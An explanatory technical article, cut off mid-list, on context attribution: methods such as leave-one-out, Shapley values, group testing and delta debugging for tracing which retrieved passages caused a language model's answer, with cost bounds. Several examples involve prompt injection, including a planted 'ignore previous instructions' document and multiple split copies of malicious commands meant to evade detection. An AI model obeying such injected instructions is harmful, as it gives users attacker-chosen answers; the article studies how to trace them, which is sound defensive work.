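# Finding the Context Documents Behind a Language Model's Answer with Few Model Calls

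## What makes a document a source of an answer, and what does a model call cost?

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In many products, a search step first fetches documents that look relevant, and the system pastes them into the model's input with the user's question so that the model doesn't answer from its training alone. The pasted material is the context. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the context led the model to its answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem under that name, and *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls it context traceback.

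Suppose a user asks why the cheese slides off a pizza, and a system with 200 passages in its context recommends putting glue in the sauce. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, once gave this advice, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to a joke comment on Reddit that had ended up in the context. Whoever runs such a system wants to know which of the 200 passages caused the answer, and whether there is more than one. Passages that aren't jokes can also cause wrong answers. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims describes a BBC journalist who published a blog post with false claims and found Google repeating them the next day.

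One shortcut is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested what this report depends on. A model keeps a cache of intermediate values for the tokens it has processed. After the model answered, the researchers altered or deleted the document's part of the cache, then asked whether the answer had come from the context or from the model's own knowledge. On a controlled factual task with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the report never changed. When they instead swapped in the cached values of the question and answer from another run with identical wording, every eligible report matched the other run. The report therefore depends on the cached values of the question and answer, and no longer on those of the document. Those values may well reflect the true source, and the experiment tested a choice between two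 kinds of source, not among 200 passages. But the report is not an independent check of where the answer came from, which would require changing the context and running the model again.

### Changing the context and scoring the answer

A document here means one unit of the context, which can be a retrieved document, a passage or a sentence. The investigator chooses the unit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, and Wang and colleagues mostly use passages of 100 words. $D$ is the set of all $n$ documents. The answer $R$ is the text that the model generated from the full context. $R$ stays fixed throughout the investigation, while the subset $S$ of documents that the model sees varies. The value function $v(S)$ measures how strongly the model supports $R$ when it sees only the question and the documents in $S$.

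There are three common choices for it. The most direct is the probability of the answer, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of $R$ given everything before it. This product can be very small for long answers. An answer of 50 tokens, each at probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.005. Many methods therefore use the second choice, the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum over tokens. The third is an exact-match indicator, which is 1 if the model's new output is the same as $R$ and 0 otherwise.

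The choice of measure can change which document appears to have the larger effect. Suppose adding one document raises the probability of the answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, and adding another raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Measured in probability, the second effect is about 40 times the first. Measured in natural logarithms, the first is larger, at 4.6 against 0.6. An indicator based only on the model's most likely output may detect neither effect.

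A removal test is a model call with some documents taken out, and an inclusion test is a model call with only some documents kept. Both evaluate $v$ on a subset of the documents. Removing a document tests whether it was necessary for the answer, while keeping only that document tests whether it was sufficient. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use both tests in their evaluation, comparing accuracy under the full context, no context, the full context minus the top-ranked documents, and the top-ranked documents alone. Taking a document out usually means deleting its tokens, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a placeholder could replace it.

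The answer being traced can be a single sentence in a longer response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score such a sentence by computing its probability given the context, the question and the response up to that point. When the model reasons its way to a conclusion, the earlier sentences stay fixed while the documents vary, so a document that shaped the reasoning but did not directly affect the conclusion can score near zero. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that score each generation step and add up only the prompt's direct influence, because they discard any influence that passed through text the model had already written. This hardly matters for a short factual answer, but when a conclusion follows a page of reasoning, it is safer to score the reasoning and the conclusion together.

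### Causing an answer and supporting it

A document can be a source of an answer because it caused the answer or because it supports it, and in practice it may do one without the other. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. Their contributive sources were training examples, and they left documents in the context to an appendix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the terms to the context. Support is a relation between two texts, so it can be checked without running the model again. One common test is whether a reader could truthfully put "according to this document" in front of the claim. Finding causes requires an intervention, because whether a document caused the answer is a fact about the model's behaviour.

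Corroborative and contributive methods differ most clearly when a model misreads a passage. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a case where the question was which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google's system found the right tourism website but answered the Neuse River instead of the Little River. A corroborative method has no source to cite for this answer, because a page that gives the right river does not support the wrong one. If the model took the name from a sentence on that page and garbled it, a contributive method would rank the page first, and the operator would know which page to check. But the article reports no removal test, and the model may have produced "Neuse" from its training.

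A passage can also support an answer without having much effect on it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage that correctly states that a function works in version 1.x of pandas, a software library for data analysis. If the model's weights already hold that fact, deleting the passage changes almost nothing, so methods based on removal give it a score near zero. That score is correct by the causal standard, but someone who wants evidence to show a user would consider it a failure.

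Citations in a finished product do not establish that the cited pages support the answer or that they produced it. In an analysis for *The New York Times*, the startup Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder reports that, under the newer of two models, the linked pages did not fully support 56 percent of the correct answers. Google disputes the benchmark, and Oumi's checker is an AI model that can err. Even if the linked pages had fully supported every answer, the audit would not have shown which pages produced the answers.

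The search methods that use few model calls look for true sources, meaning documents whose presence in the context helps cause the answer.

### Three scores on three small contexts

Calling a document a cause is still vague when documents act together. Three scores make it precise in three different ways. The leave-one-out score of document $i$ is the drop in the value function when that document alone goes missing from the full context:

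$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

The single-document score is the value function when document $i$ is the whole context:

$$\mathrm{single}_i = v(\{i\}).$$

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over everything in between:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose the documents are added to an empty context one by one. The Shapley value of document $i$ is the average amount that $v$ rises when $i$ is added, taken over all $n!$ orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in $S$ come before $i$.

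In the following examples, the value function is the exact-match indicator, and we assume that the model never produces the answer from an empty context, so $v(\varnothing)=0$. Each context has 200 documents, of which only one or two affect the value.

**The answer needs one document.** The model recommends glue exactly when the joke comment is present. Removing the comment takes $v$ from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out score is 1. The comment alone yields the answer, so its single-document score is 1. Adding the comment raises $v$ from 0 to 1 in every order, so its Shapley value is 1. All other documents get 0 on all three scores, so any of the scores identifies the comment as the source.

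**Some answers need two documents together.** Wang and colleagues use the question "Who is taller, Alice or Charlie?" One document states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Removing either document prevents this conclusion, so both have a leave-one-out score of 1. Neither is enough alone, so both have a single-document score of 0, the same as the 198 irrelevant documents. When computing the Shapley value, $v$ increases by 1 when the second of the pair is added. Each document is second in half of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

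**Two documents that each suffice.** Another example from the same paper concerns the release date of the second season of the series *Andor*. One document gives the date, April 22, 2025. The other is an injected instruction to ignore previous instructions and output that same date. Remove either, and the other still produces the answer: both leave-one-out scores are 0. Each alone is enough, so both single-document scores are 1. In a random order $v$ jumps when the first of the two arrives, and again each gets 1/2. (A corroborative method would pick out only the honest document, since an instruction to print a date does not support the claim that the date is right.)

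| Context | Leave-one-out | Single-document | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two needed together | 1 each | 0 each | 1/2 each |
| Two that each suffice | 0 each | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Wang and colleagues name the last two patterns after games in game theory. In a unanimity game, the answer appears exactly when all documents in some set are present; in an existence game, it appears exactly when at least one of them is. Both patterns extend to larger sets. With five documents that each suffice, every leave-one-out score is still 0 and every Shapley value falls to 1/5, because the Shapley values of all documents must add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, which is 1 here. An attacker who plants many copies of such a document therefore keeps each copy's leave-one-out score at 0 and lowers its Shapley value, while its single-document score stays at 1.

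Leave-one-out and the single-document score can both miss every source, so running both is not always enough. In a fourth context, documents A and B together suffice for the answer, and so do C and D together. Removing any one document leaves the other pair intact, so all four leave-one-out scores are 0. No single document is enough, so all four single-document scores are also 0. By symmetry, each document's Shapley value is 1/4. This pattern is plausible. In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues plant several copies of a malicious instruction and split each copy across two neighbouring passages.

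With real probabilities, the zeros become small numbers. Suppose that in the *Andor* context the answer has probability 0.98 with both documents, 0.95 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither. Each document then has a leave-one-out score of 0.03, a single-document score of 0.95 and a Shapley value of 0.485. A score of 0.03 is hard to distinguish from the small shifts caused by deleting any passage. The single-document score doesn't subtract a baseline, so it can be high for irrelevant passages. A model asked which of two people is taller might name Alice about half the time with an empty context, and every irrelevant passage would then score near 0.5.

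All three scores also apply to a group of documents treated as a single unit, which makes it possible to search by splitting and pruning groups.

### What a budget counts

The natural unit of compute is the model call, meaning one run of the model on an altered context. Leave-one-out and the single-document score each need $n$ calls beyond the original run. The exact Shapley value requires evaluating $v$ on every subset, and 200 documents have $2^{200}$ subsets, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. In practice, one estimates it by sampling random orders, which takes roughly $n$ calls per order. Twenty orders of 200 documents take about 4,000 calls.

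Counting calls alone is misleading, since a call on one passage and a call on 199 passages are very different things. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use a standard approximation: running a model with $P$ parameters over $T$ tokens takes about $2PT$ arithmetic operations. If each of the $n$ documents has $T$ tokens, every leave-one-out call runs over $n-1$ documents, and the total is

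$$2PT\,n(n-1).$$

The single-document score takes the same number of calls, each on one document, for a total of $2PTn$. Making those calls on the full context takes $n-1$ times as much compute, or 199 times as much for 200 passages. The table is based on three assumptions: a 100-word passage is about 130 tokens, no computation is reused between calls, and the input contains only the passages.

| How to spend 200 calls | Passages processed | Tokens |
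|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 200 | 26,000 |
| One random order for the Shapley value | 20,100 | about 2.6 million |
| Full context minus one passage | 39,800 | about 5.2 million |

The approximation underestimates the computation for long contexts because it leaves out attention between all pairs of tokens, which grows with the square of the length. It also underestimates the computation for short contexts because it ignores the question and the answer, which every call has to include. Leaving these out makes little difference for a context of 26,000 tokens, but it matters for a single passage. With 100 extra tokens per call, the ratio for 200 passages drops from 199 to about 113.

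Measured times differ in the direction the simple formula predicts, but by less. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, Wang and colleagues used contexts averaging 11,214 words, or about 112 passages of 100 words. With a model of 8 billion parameters, scoring every passage alone took 4.2 seconds per answer and leave-one-out took 192.1 seconds. Leave-one-out therefore took 46 times as long, while the formula predicts 111 times. The fixed overhead of each call probably explains most of the difference. The formula is more accurate when comparing methods that both use long contexts. It predicts that computing the Shapley value with five random orders should take 2.5 times as long as leave-one-out on this dataset, and the measured time of 455.9 seconds is 2.4 times as long.

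The compute a call takes also depends on what the model does in it. To score a fixed answer, one gives the model the altered context, the question and the original answer, and reads the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach. It samples the original response, then feeds the same tokens back in and collects their log-probabilities. The model processes all tokens of the answer in one pass. Generating a new answer takes one sequential step per token, and one must then compare the new text with the old.

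Liu and colleagues report that on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, contexts averaged 38 paragraphs and 4,116 tokens, and generating one answer took 51.7 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor). Regenerating the answer with each paragraph removed in turn would take about 33 GPU-minutes per question. Scoring the fixed answer avoids the generation steps, but they note that leave-one-out on a long context can still take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the answer did.

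Scoring a fixed answer requires access to the model's probabilities. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the output text, not token probabilities, gradients or attention weights. Each test then requires generating a new answer, and the value function has to compare texts. Wang and colleagues use the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. An exact-match indicator also works for short answers, but it is coarse, because it stays at 1 when removing a document halves the answer's probability without changing the answer. A changed answer is also weaker evidence if the system does not always give the same output. According to The Decoder, Google's AI Overviews can differ between identical searches seconds apart, so an answer that changes after one removal might have changed anyway. The investigator has to repeat calls to check, which leaves fewer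 for other tests.

Two methods that make the same number of calls can therefore differ a hundredfold in the number of tokens they use, and their cost per token can differ too. A claim that a method is cheap means little without the number of calls, the context length of each call, whether the calls score or generate text, and what access the method requires.

### Measuring whether a method found the right documents

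In an ordinary context nobody knows the true sources in advance. One way around this is to plant them. In their main experiments with instructions hidden in documents, Wang and colleagues insert a command to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in a long text, let the model produce the wrong answer, and see whether a method finds the passages with the command. If $\Gamma$ is the set of planted documents and $\Omega$ the set that the method reports, then

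$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\Omega \cap \Gamma|}{|\Omega|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\Omega \cap \Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}.$$

Precision is the share of reported documents that are planted, recall the share of planted documents that the method reports.

Low precision or recall may reflect the experimental set-up rather than the search method. By default, every method in these experiments reports five passages, so precision cannot exceed 0.2 when only one passage is planted. A passage counts as planted if it contains any part of a command, so if a passage boundary splits one of the five commands, there are six planted passages and recall cannot exceed 5/6.

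A deeper problem with planting is that it counts a document as a source because the experimenter meant it to be one. If the context contains five copies of a command, the model's output may depend on some far more than on others, yet the measure rewards a method for finding any of them. Wang and colleagues also test for cause more directly, by deleting the reported passages and counting how often the model still gives the wrong answer.

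The top-$k$ log-probability drop does the same kind of thing without any planting. Take the $k$ documents with the highest scores, call them $T_k$, remove them, and see how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

$$\log p(R \mid D) - \log p(R \mid D \setminus T_k).$$

A larger drop means that the method picked documents that matter more. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the drop is 6.8 in natural logarithms. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k=1$, because leave-one-out ranks documents by exactly this quantity. In the *Andor* context, however, removing any single document has little effect, so a perfect method and a useless one produce nearly the same drop at $k=1$. Finding both documents leads to a larger drop only when $k$ is at least 2.

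The linear datamodeling score asks more of a method. It tests whether the scores predict the effect of removals in general, beyond the removal of the top few. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took it from earlier work on attributing model behaviour to training data. One draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the documents and computes the true value $v(S_j)$ for each. For the prediction, one adds up the scores $s_i$ of the documents present in $S_j$. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists:

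$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\{v(S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} s_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^m\Bigr).$$

A rank correlation compares only how the predictions and the true values order the subsets. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

A score somewhat below 1 on this measure can mean that the attributions are bad, or that they are good but the answer's sources interact. The toy contexts show the second case. The answer needs both statements about Alice, Bob and Charlie, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Adding these values gives predictions of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for neither statement, only the first, only the second, and both. The true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the rank correlation is 0.82, even though the two statements correctly receive equal credit. The correlation is also 0.82 for two documents that each suffice alone.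 A sum cannot express that the second document matters only when the first is present, or only when it is absent. In the context with one needed document, the correlation is 1.

The top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score don't need planted documents, so both can be computed for any answer from a model whose probabilities one can read. But both use further removals to evaluate scores that are already based on removal, which Trinh and colleagues object to. If removal is a poor measure of influence, neither metric will detect it.

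## How few model calls could be enough in principle?

Leave-one-out makes 200 calls for 200 documents, and nearly all of them show only that one document is irrelevant. Testing groups of documents can take far fewer calls, and a counting argument gives the minimum number. The argument treats each call as a yes/no test of whether the model still gives the original answer. If the call generates text, the result is "yes" when the new text matches the original answer. If the call scores the original answer instead, the result is "yes" when the answer's probability stays above some cutoff.

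With $T$ calls there are $2^T$ possible sequences of yes and no. If $k$ of the $n$ documents are sources, they could form any of $\binom{n}{k}$ sets. No method can distinguish two sets that produce the same sequence, so a method that always finds the right set needs $2^T \ge \binom{n}{k}$, or

$$T \ge \log_2\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of 200 documents is the source, there are 200 possibilities. The base-2 logarithm of 200 is 7.6, so the minimum is 8 calls. With five sources, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets, and the minimum is 32 calls. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, call this the counting bound. They also give a version for methods that sometimes fail. If all sets are equally likely, the chance of naming the right set of $k$ sources among $n$ documents after $T$ calls is at most $2^T/\binom{n}{k}$. For five sources, that is 42 percent after 30 calls and 0.04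 percent after 20. If the number of sources is unknown but at most five, there are only about 3 percent more possible sets, and the minimum is still 32 calls.

The bound covers yes/no answers only. A log-probability can carry more than one bit, which regression on random removals makes use of.

### Group testing

During the Second World War, the United States Army screened conscripts for syphilis, and most of the blood tests came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive one means that at least one man in it has the disease. His proposal started group testing, the study of how to find a few positive items by testing pools of items.

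Dorfman's own scheme has two stages: test the pools, then test every member of each positive pool. With the best pool size it takes at most $2\sqrt{nk}$ tests, or about 63 for five sources among 200 documents. Binary splitting does better by halving a positive group until one item remains. Suppose that the joke comment about glue is document 137 of 200 and that nothing else matters:

| Call | Documents kept | Does the model recommend glue? | Remaining candidates |
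|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | no | 101–200 |
| 2 | 101–150 | yes | 101–150 |
| 3 | 101–125 | no | 126–150 |
| 4 | 126–138 | yes | 126–138 |
| 5 | 126–132 | no | 133–138 |
| 6 | 133–135 | no | 136–138 |
| 7 | 136–137 | yes | 136–137 |
| 8 | 136 | no | 137 |

The search takes 8 calls, the minimum, while scoring each of the 200 passages alone takes 200. But the 8 calls process 201 passages in total, about as many as scoring each alone, so the search saves only the fixed overhead of 192 calls. It saves much more compute in removal tests. Removing the same eight groups instead of keeping them means processing 1,399 passages in total, against 39,800 for leave-one-out.

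When there are several sources, one can find the first, set it aside and repeat the search on the rest. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) shows that this takes at most $k\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + k + 1$ tests to find $k$ sources among $n$ documents, even if $k$ is unknown. For five sources among 200 documents, that is 46 tests. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) points out that this method wastes tests at the start of each round, when the groups are so large that they almost certainly contain a source and the result is easy to predict.

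Frank Hwang's generalized binary splitting avoids this by starting with smaller groups. In the simplified version that Aldridge and colleagues describe, one divides the documents into $k$ groups of $n/k$ and searches each group separately. This takes $k\log_2(n/k)$ calls plus a term proportional to $k$. Searching five groups of 40 documents each takes at most 40 calls, with six halvings for each of the five sources and up to ten calls to check whether a group still contains a source. Using this version requires knowing $k$ at least roughly.

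All of these savings depend on only a small share of the documents being sources. Aldridge and colleagues cite Riccio and Colbourn's result that no method that must always be right can beat testing each item individually once $k$ reaches $0.369n$, which is 74 sources for 200 documents.

Binary splitting also needs each result before the next group can be chosen. If calls can run in parallel, fixing all groups in advance may be faster. Aldridge and colleagues show that random designs of this kind approach the counting bound for large $n$ if a small chance of error is acceptable and $k$ grows no faster than about $n^{0.41}$.

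### Choosing between removal and inclusion

Group testing assumes that a test is positive exactly when the group contains at least one of the items sought. With a single source, this holds for both removal and inclusion tests. With several sources, whether it holds depends on how they act together. Let $K$ be the set of true sources.

If the answer needs all of them, as with the two statements about Alice, Bob and Charlie, then for any removed group $G$,

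$$v(D\setminus G)=0 \iff G\cap K\neq\varnothing.$$

A removal test is therefore an ordinary group test in which losing the answer counts as positive. If each source suffices alone, as in the *Andor* context, it is the inclusion test that works, and obtaining the answer counts as positive:

$$v(G)=1 \iff G\cap K\neq\varnothing.$$

In both cases all the call counts above carry over unchanged.

Using the wrong test can lead the search to a document that didn't contribute to the answer. Suppose documents 30 and 137 each suffice for the release date, and the search uses removal tests. Removing documents 1–100 leaves the answer intact because 137 is still there, so the search moves on to 101–200. Removing 101–150 also leaves it intact, because document 30 is back in the context. No later removal changes the answer either, and the search ends by naming document 200. One more call, with only document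 200 removed, would reveal the mistake but wouldn't identify document 30 or 137.

Two calls can often rule out one of the patterns if the documents are split randomly into two halves and each call keeps only one half. If both halves yield the answer, no document is necessary, because each is missing from one of the halves. If neither does, no document is sufficient alone, provided that extra documents never destroy the answer. With five sources that are all necessary or all sufficient alone, the chance of getting one of these two results is 15/16; with two sources it is 1/2. But ruling out one pattern does not establish the other. For example, when A and B together suffice and so do C and D, no document is necessary or sufficient alone, yet a split can still have both halves yield the answer, or neither.

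### Finding one set that is enough

An investigator who doesn't know the pattern can ask for less: a small set of documents that still produces the answer and from which nothing can go. Programmers have the same problem when a long input crashes a program and they want the short piece of it that matters. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this search and named it delta debugging. Applied to documents, their minimizing algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

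1. Split the context into two groups and keep each one alone. If a group preserves the answer, discard everything else and start again with that group.
2. If no group is enough, remove each group in turn. If the answer survives, leave that group out and continue with the rest, at the same group size.
3. If no removal works either, split the context into twice as many groups and repeat. Stop when every group is a single document and removing any of them destroys the answer.

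In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the same work, Zeller traces the algorithm on eight elements, of which 1, 7 and 8 are all needed to reproduce the failure. No half or quarter of the elements is enough on its own. The algorithm succeeds in removing 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, then 2, and the last tests confirm that the other three must stay. The search takes 19 tests.

If one document suffices and every context containing it yields the answer, ddmin needs at most $2\log_2 n$ calls, or about 15 for 200 documents. In the worst case, it needs $n^2+3n$, or 40,600. Zeller's examples show that ddmin needs few tests when little remains at the end. For a crash in the Mozilla browser, it reduced 95 user actions to 3 in 82 tests and 896 lines of HTML to 1 line in 57. For a crash in a C compiler, it reduced 755 characters to 77, which took more than 730 tests.

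QuickXplain keeps the cost closer to that of group testing. Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, designed it to explain why a set of constraints has no solution, using a divide-and-conquer strategy. For documents, the idea is to keep the first half of the context fixed while searching the second half for whatever the answer still needs. One then keeps only what this search found and searches the first half in the same way. Each search splits its half again. On Zeller's example this takes 8 calls:

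| Call | Documents kept | Answer? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | no | 5–8 contains a necessary document |
| 2 | 1–6 | no | so does 7–8 |
| 3 | 1–7 | no | keep 8 |
| 4 | 1–6, 8 | no | keep 7 |
| 5 | 1–4, 7, 8 | yes | drop 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 7, 8 | no | 1–4 contains a necessary document |
| 7 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | yes | drop 3 and 4 |
| 8 | 1, 7, 8 | yes | drop 2, keep 1 |

Finding a minimal set of $k$ documents among $n$ takes about $2k\log_2(n/k)+2k$ calls in the worst case. With 200 documents, that is about 17 calls when the set has one document and 63 when it has five.

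QuickXplain's efficiency depends on monotonicity, the condition that adding documents never destroys the answer. ddmin doesn't need monotonicity, but it guarantees only that removing any single document from the final set changes the answer, which Zeller calls 1-minimality. Suppose one document says to double all prices and another says to halve them. Removing either changes the answer, but removing both doesn't, so ddmin can stop with both still in the set. Checking that no smaller subset of a $k$-document set gives the same answer takes up to $2^k-2$ calls. If monotonicity holds, checking the single removals is enough.

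### Minimal sets for prompts and long texts

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, search for minimal sets in the texts that language models answer from. In one of their examples, journalists use a model to extract officers' names from police files, then have to check its answers against documents dozens of pages long. The obvious method is to remove one sentence at a time for as long as the model still gives the same answer. On QASPER, with texts averaging 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the original question.

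Their system, BLIP, first looks for a small part of the text that reproduces the answer, for example by ranking passages by relevance. It then shrinks this part until removing any sentence would change the answer. They report a total cost comparable to that of the original question. This is possible because a call on a few sentences costs little and providers charge a half or a quarter of the normal price for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier call.

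Shortcuts that use fewer model calls often fail to find a sufficient set. When Lin and colleagues asked three models which sentences their answers came from, those sentences reproduced the answer in 53 to 74 percent of cases on average, depending on the model. Retrieving the most relevant tenth of the text reproduced it in 49 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. BLIP's sentences always reproduce the answer by construction, but this doesn't show that the model relied on them when it had the full text, which may contain another sufficient passage.

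Lin and colleagues also measured how often monotonicity holds. Across three datasets, a strong version of it held for 88 to 94 percent of tasks on average, depending on the model, and a weak version held for 97 to 99 percent. The strong version is therefore good enough for a first search, but the result still needs checking.

Other researchers have used delta debugging to shorten model inputs. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) reduces an input while preserving a model's prediction, and *SkillReducer* (2026) removes clauses from the descriptions an agent uses to choose among its skills. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied ddmin to a 1,749-character worked example in a prompt for translating programming tasks into logic. Across six models and two sampling temperatures, they could remove an average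 of 65.3 percent of the characters without changing the output. The figure ranged from 38 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, so a set that is minimal for one model need not be minimal for another. However, one example prompt is weak evidence about contexts of 200 documents. These are also compression tasks, which require only one sufficient set.

### From one minimal set to all sources

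One minimal set is often not enough for attribution. In the *Andor* context, a minimal set contains either the honest page or the injected instruction, but not both. Which one the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tries the groups. An operator who gets the honest page would conclude that nothing is wrong. If an attacker has planted five copies of an instruction, a minimal set contains one of them and the other four stay in the database. Similarly, the HTML page in Zeller's browser example contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, and ddmin returned only one.

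Zeller suggests running the search again on the remaining documents. This finds all five planted copies, but it can miss sources when minimal sets overlap. Suppose the answer needs document A together with either B or C, and the first search returns A and B. With both removed, the model no longer gives the answer, so the second search can't find C.

If the pattern is monotone, the investigator can find every source by listing all minimal sets, because a document then affects the answer in some context exactly when it belongs to at least one of them. No minimal set contains another, so any set still missing from the list lacks at least one document from each set already on it. The investigator therefore tries every way of removing one document from each known set. If the model still gives the answer after one of these removals, a new search on the remaining documents finds a new minimal set.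 If it never does, the list is complete.

This method finds all four sources in the context with the two pairs in under 70 calls, whereas leave-one-out and the single-document score together took 400 calls and missed every source. QuickXplain first finds A and B in about 31 calls at most. The model still gives the same answer when A is removed, and a second search, again of about 31 calls, finds C and D. There are no further sources, because the model no longer gives the answer when one document is removed from each pair, in any of the four combinations.

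*On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that once the answer has survived such a removal, $O(r\log(n/r))$ calls are enough to find a new set of at most $r$ documents. The method divides the remaining documents into $2r$ groups and removes each group in turn, leaving it out if the answer survives. At most $r$ groups can contain a document from the set it finally finds, so each round discards at least half of the documents.

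Showing that the list is complete takes the most calls. With $s$ separate sets of $r$ documents each, there are $r^s$ combinations to try, so three sets of three take 27 calls and ten sets of three take 59,049. Accepting some error avoids this exponential growth. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) gives a method that uses $O(sr\log(ns))$ chosen tests and $O(s/\epsilon)$ random ones. With high probability, the pattern it learns is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of contexts drawn from the same distribution as the random tests. The method can still miss a minimal set that rarely decides the answer in those contexts.

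### When any pattern is possible

Without monotonicity, a document may matter only when certain others are present and certain others are absent. Learning theorists call a yes/no function of $n$ inputs a $k$-junta if it depends on at most $k$ of them. They call evaluating the function on chosen input values a membership query. Here each input indicates whether one document is present, and each membership query is a model call.

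By the counting argument, juntas are hard to learn even if the investigator already knows which $k$ documents matter. Those documents can be present or absent in $2^k$ combinations, and the answer can be yes or no for each. That makes $2^{2^k}$ possible patterns, so identifying the right one takes $2^k$ calls. This is 32 calls for 5 documents, 1,024 for 10 and over a million for 20.

Not knowing which documents matter makes the task harder still. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) shows that learning the function exactly takes between the order of $2^k\log n$ and $k2^k\log n$ queries. Even a function that is "yes" for only one combination of the $k$ inputs takes at least $2^k$ queries, since each "no" may rule out only one combination (Bshouty and Costa, 2017, *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*). The exponential term remains when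 some errors are allowed. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) gives a lower bound of order $2^k+\log n$ for classical algorithms that may be wrong on a fifth of inputs.

These bounds apply to learning the whole pattern. Finding a single document that makes a difference is easy under any pattern, provided that the full context yields the answer and the empty one doesn't. The first call keeps only documents 1–100. If the answer appears, the change from no to yes lies between the empty context and this one. Otherwise, it lies between this one and the full context. After 8 calls, repeatedly halving the gap leaves two contexts that differ by one document, and only the larger one yields the answer. Zeller's general delta debugging algorithm is based on the same idea. The document found this way made the difference, though perhaps only in combination with the particular documents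 that the search happened to keep.

### When a call gives the wrong result

These counts assume that each call correctly shows whether the answer survived. In binary splitting, one false result sends the search into the wrong half, and later calls cannot correct the error. If each result is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all eight are right only 43 percent of the time. Making each call three times and taking the majority result raises this to 80 percent with 24 calls in total. Making each call five times raises it to 93 percent with 40.

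Information theory gives a minimum for this case too. A result that is wrong with probability $p$ carries at most $1-h(p)$ bits, where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$ this is 0.53 bits, so reliably finding one source among 200 takes at least roughly 15 calls instead of 8, and finding five takes at least roughly 59 instead of 32. Some designs do better than simple repetition. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* cites a proof by Atia and Saligrama that a number of tests proportional to $k\log n$ is enough with high probability, even with noise.

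Comparing answers can introduce errors. When two answers differ in wording, Lin and colleagues let a language model judge whether they mean the same. On 2,000 pairs of sentences with known labels, such judges were right about 94 percent of the time. If they were equally accurate on real answers, eight judgements in a row would all be right 61 percent of the time. Requiring identical text avoids the need for a judge but tests whether the wording is the same, not the meaning. Zeller found that when a crash had to occur at the same place in the program as the original, the minimal input for one utility grew from a few characters to more than 50. Requiring the same words in a long answer could likewise make almost every document seem necessary.

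Random variation in the model's output is another source. Alfageeh and colleagues rerun each successful reduction and mark it as unresolved if the output changes. ddmin then rejects the reduction, which protects against chance matches but makes the final set larger.

Repeating a test cannot correct errors caused by which items are grouped together. In Dorfman's pools, for example, healthy blood can dilute an infected sample until the test no longer detects it. Similarly, a passage that determines the answer on its own may have little effect among 99 others, and testing the same group five times would give the same wrong result each time.

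## How does searching by splitting and pruning groups work?

In binary splitting, one wrong result can ruin the search. TracLLM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, also halves groups of documents, but it follows several groups at once and ranks them by a numerical score. The groups with the lowest scores drop out of the rest of the search, a step called pruning. The investigator first chooses $K$, the number of documents to report. The search then has four steps:

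1. Halve the context, then halve each part again, until there are more than $K$ groups.
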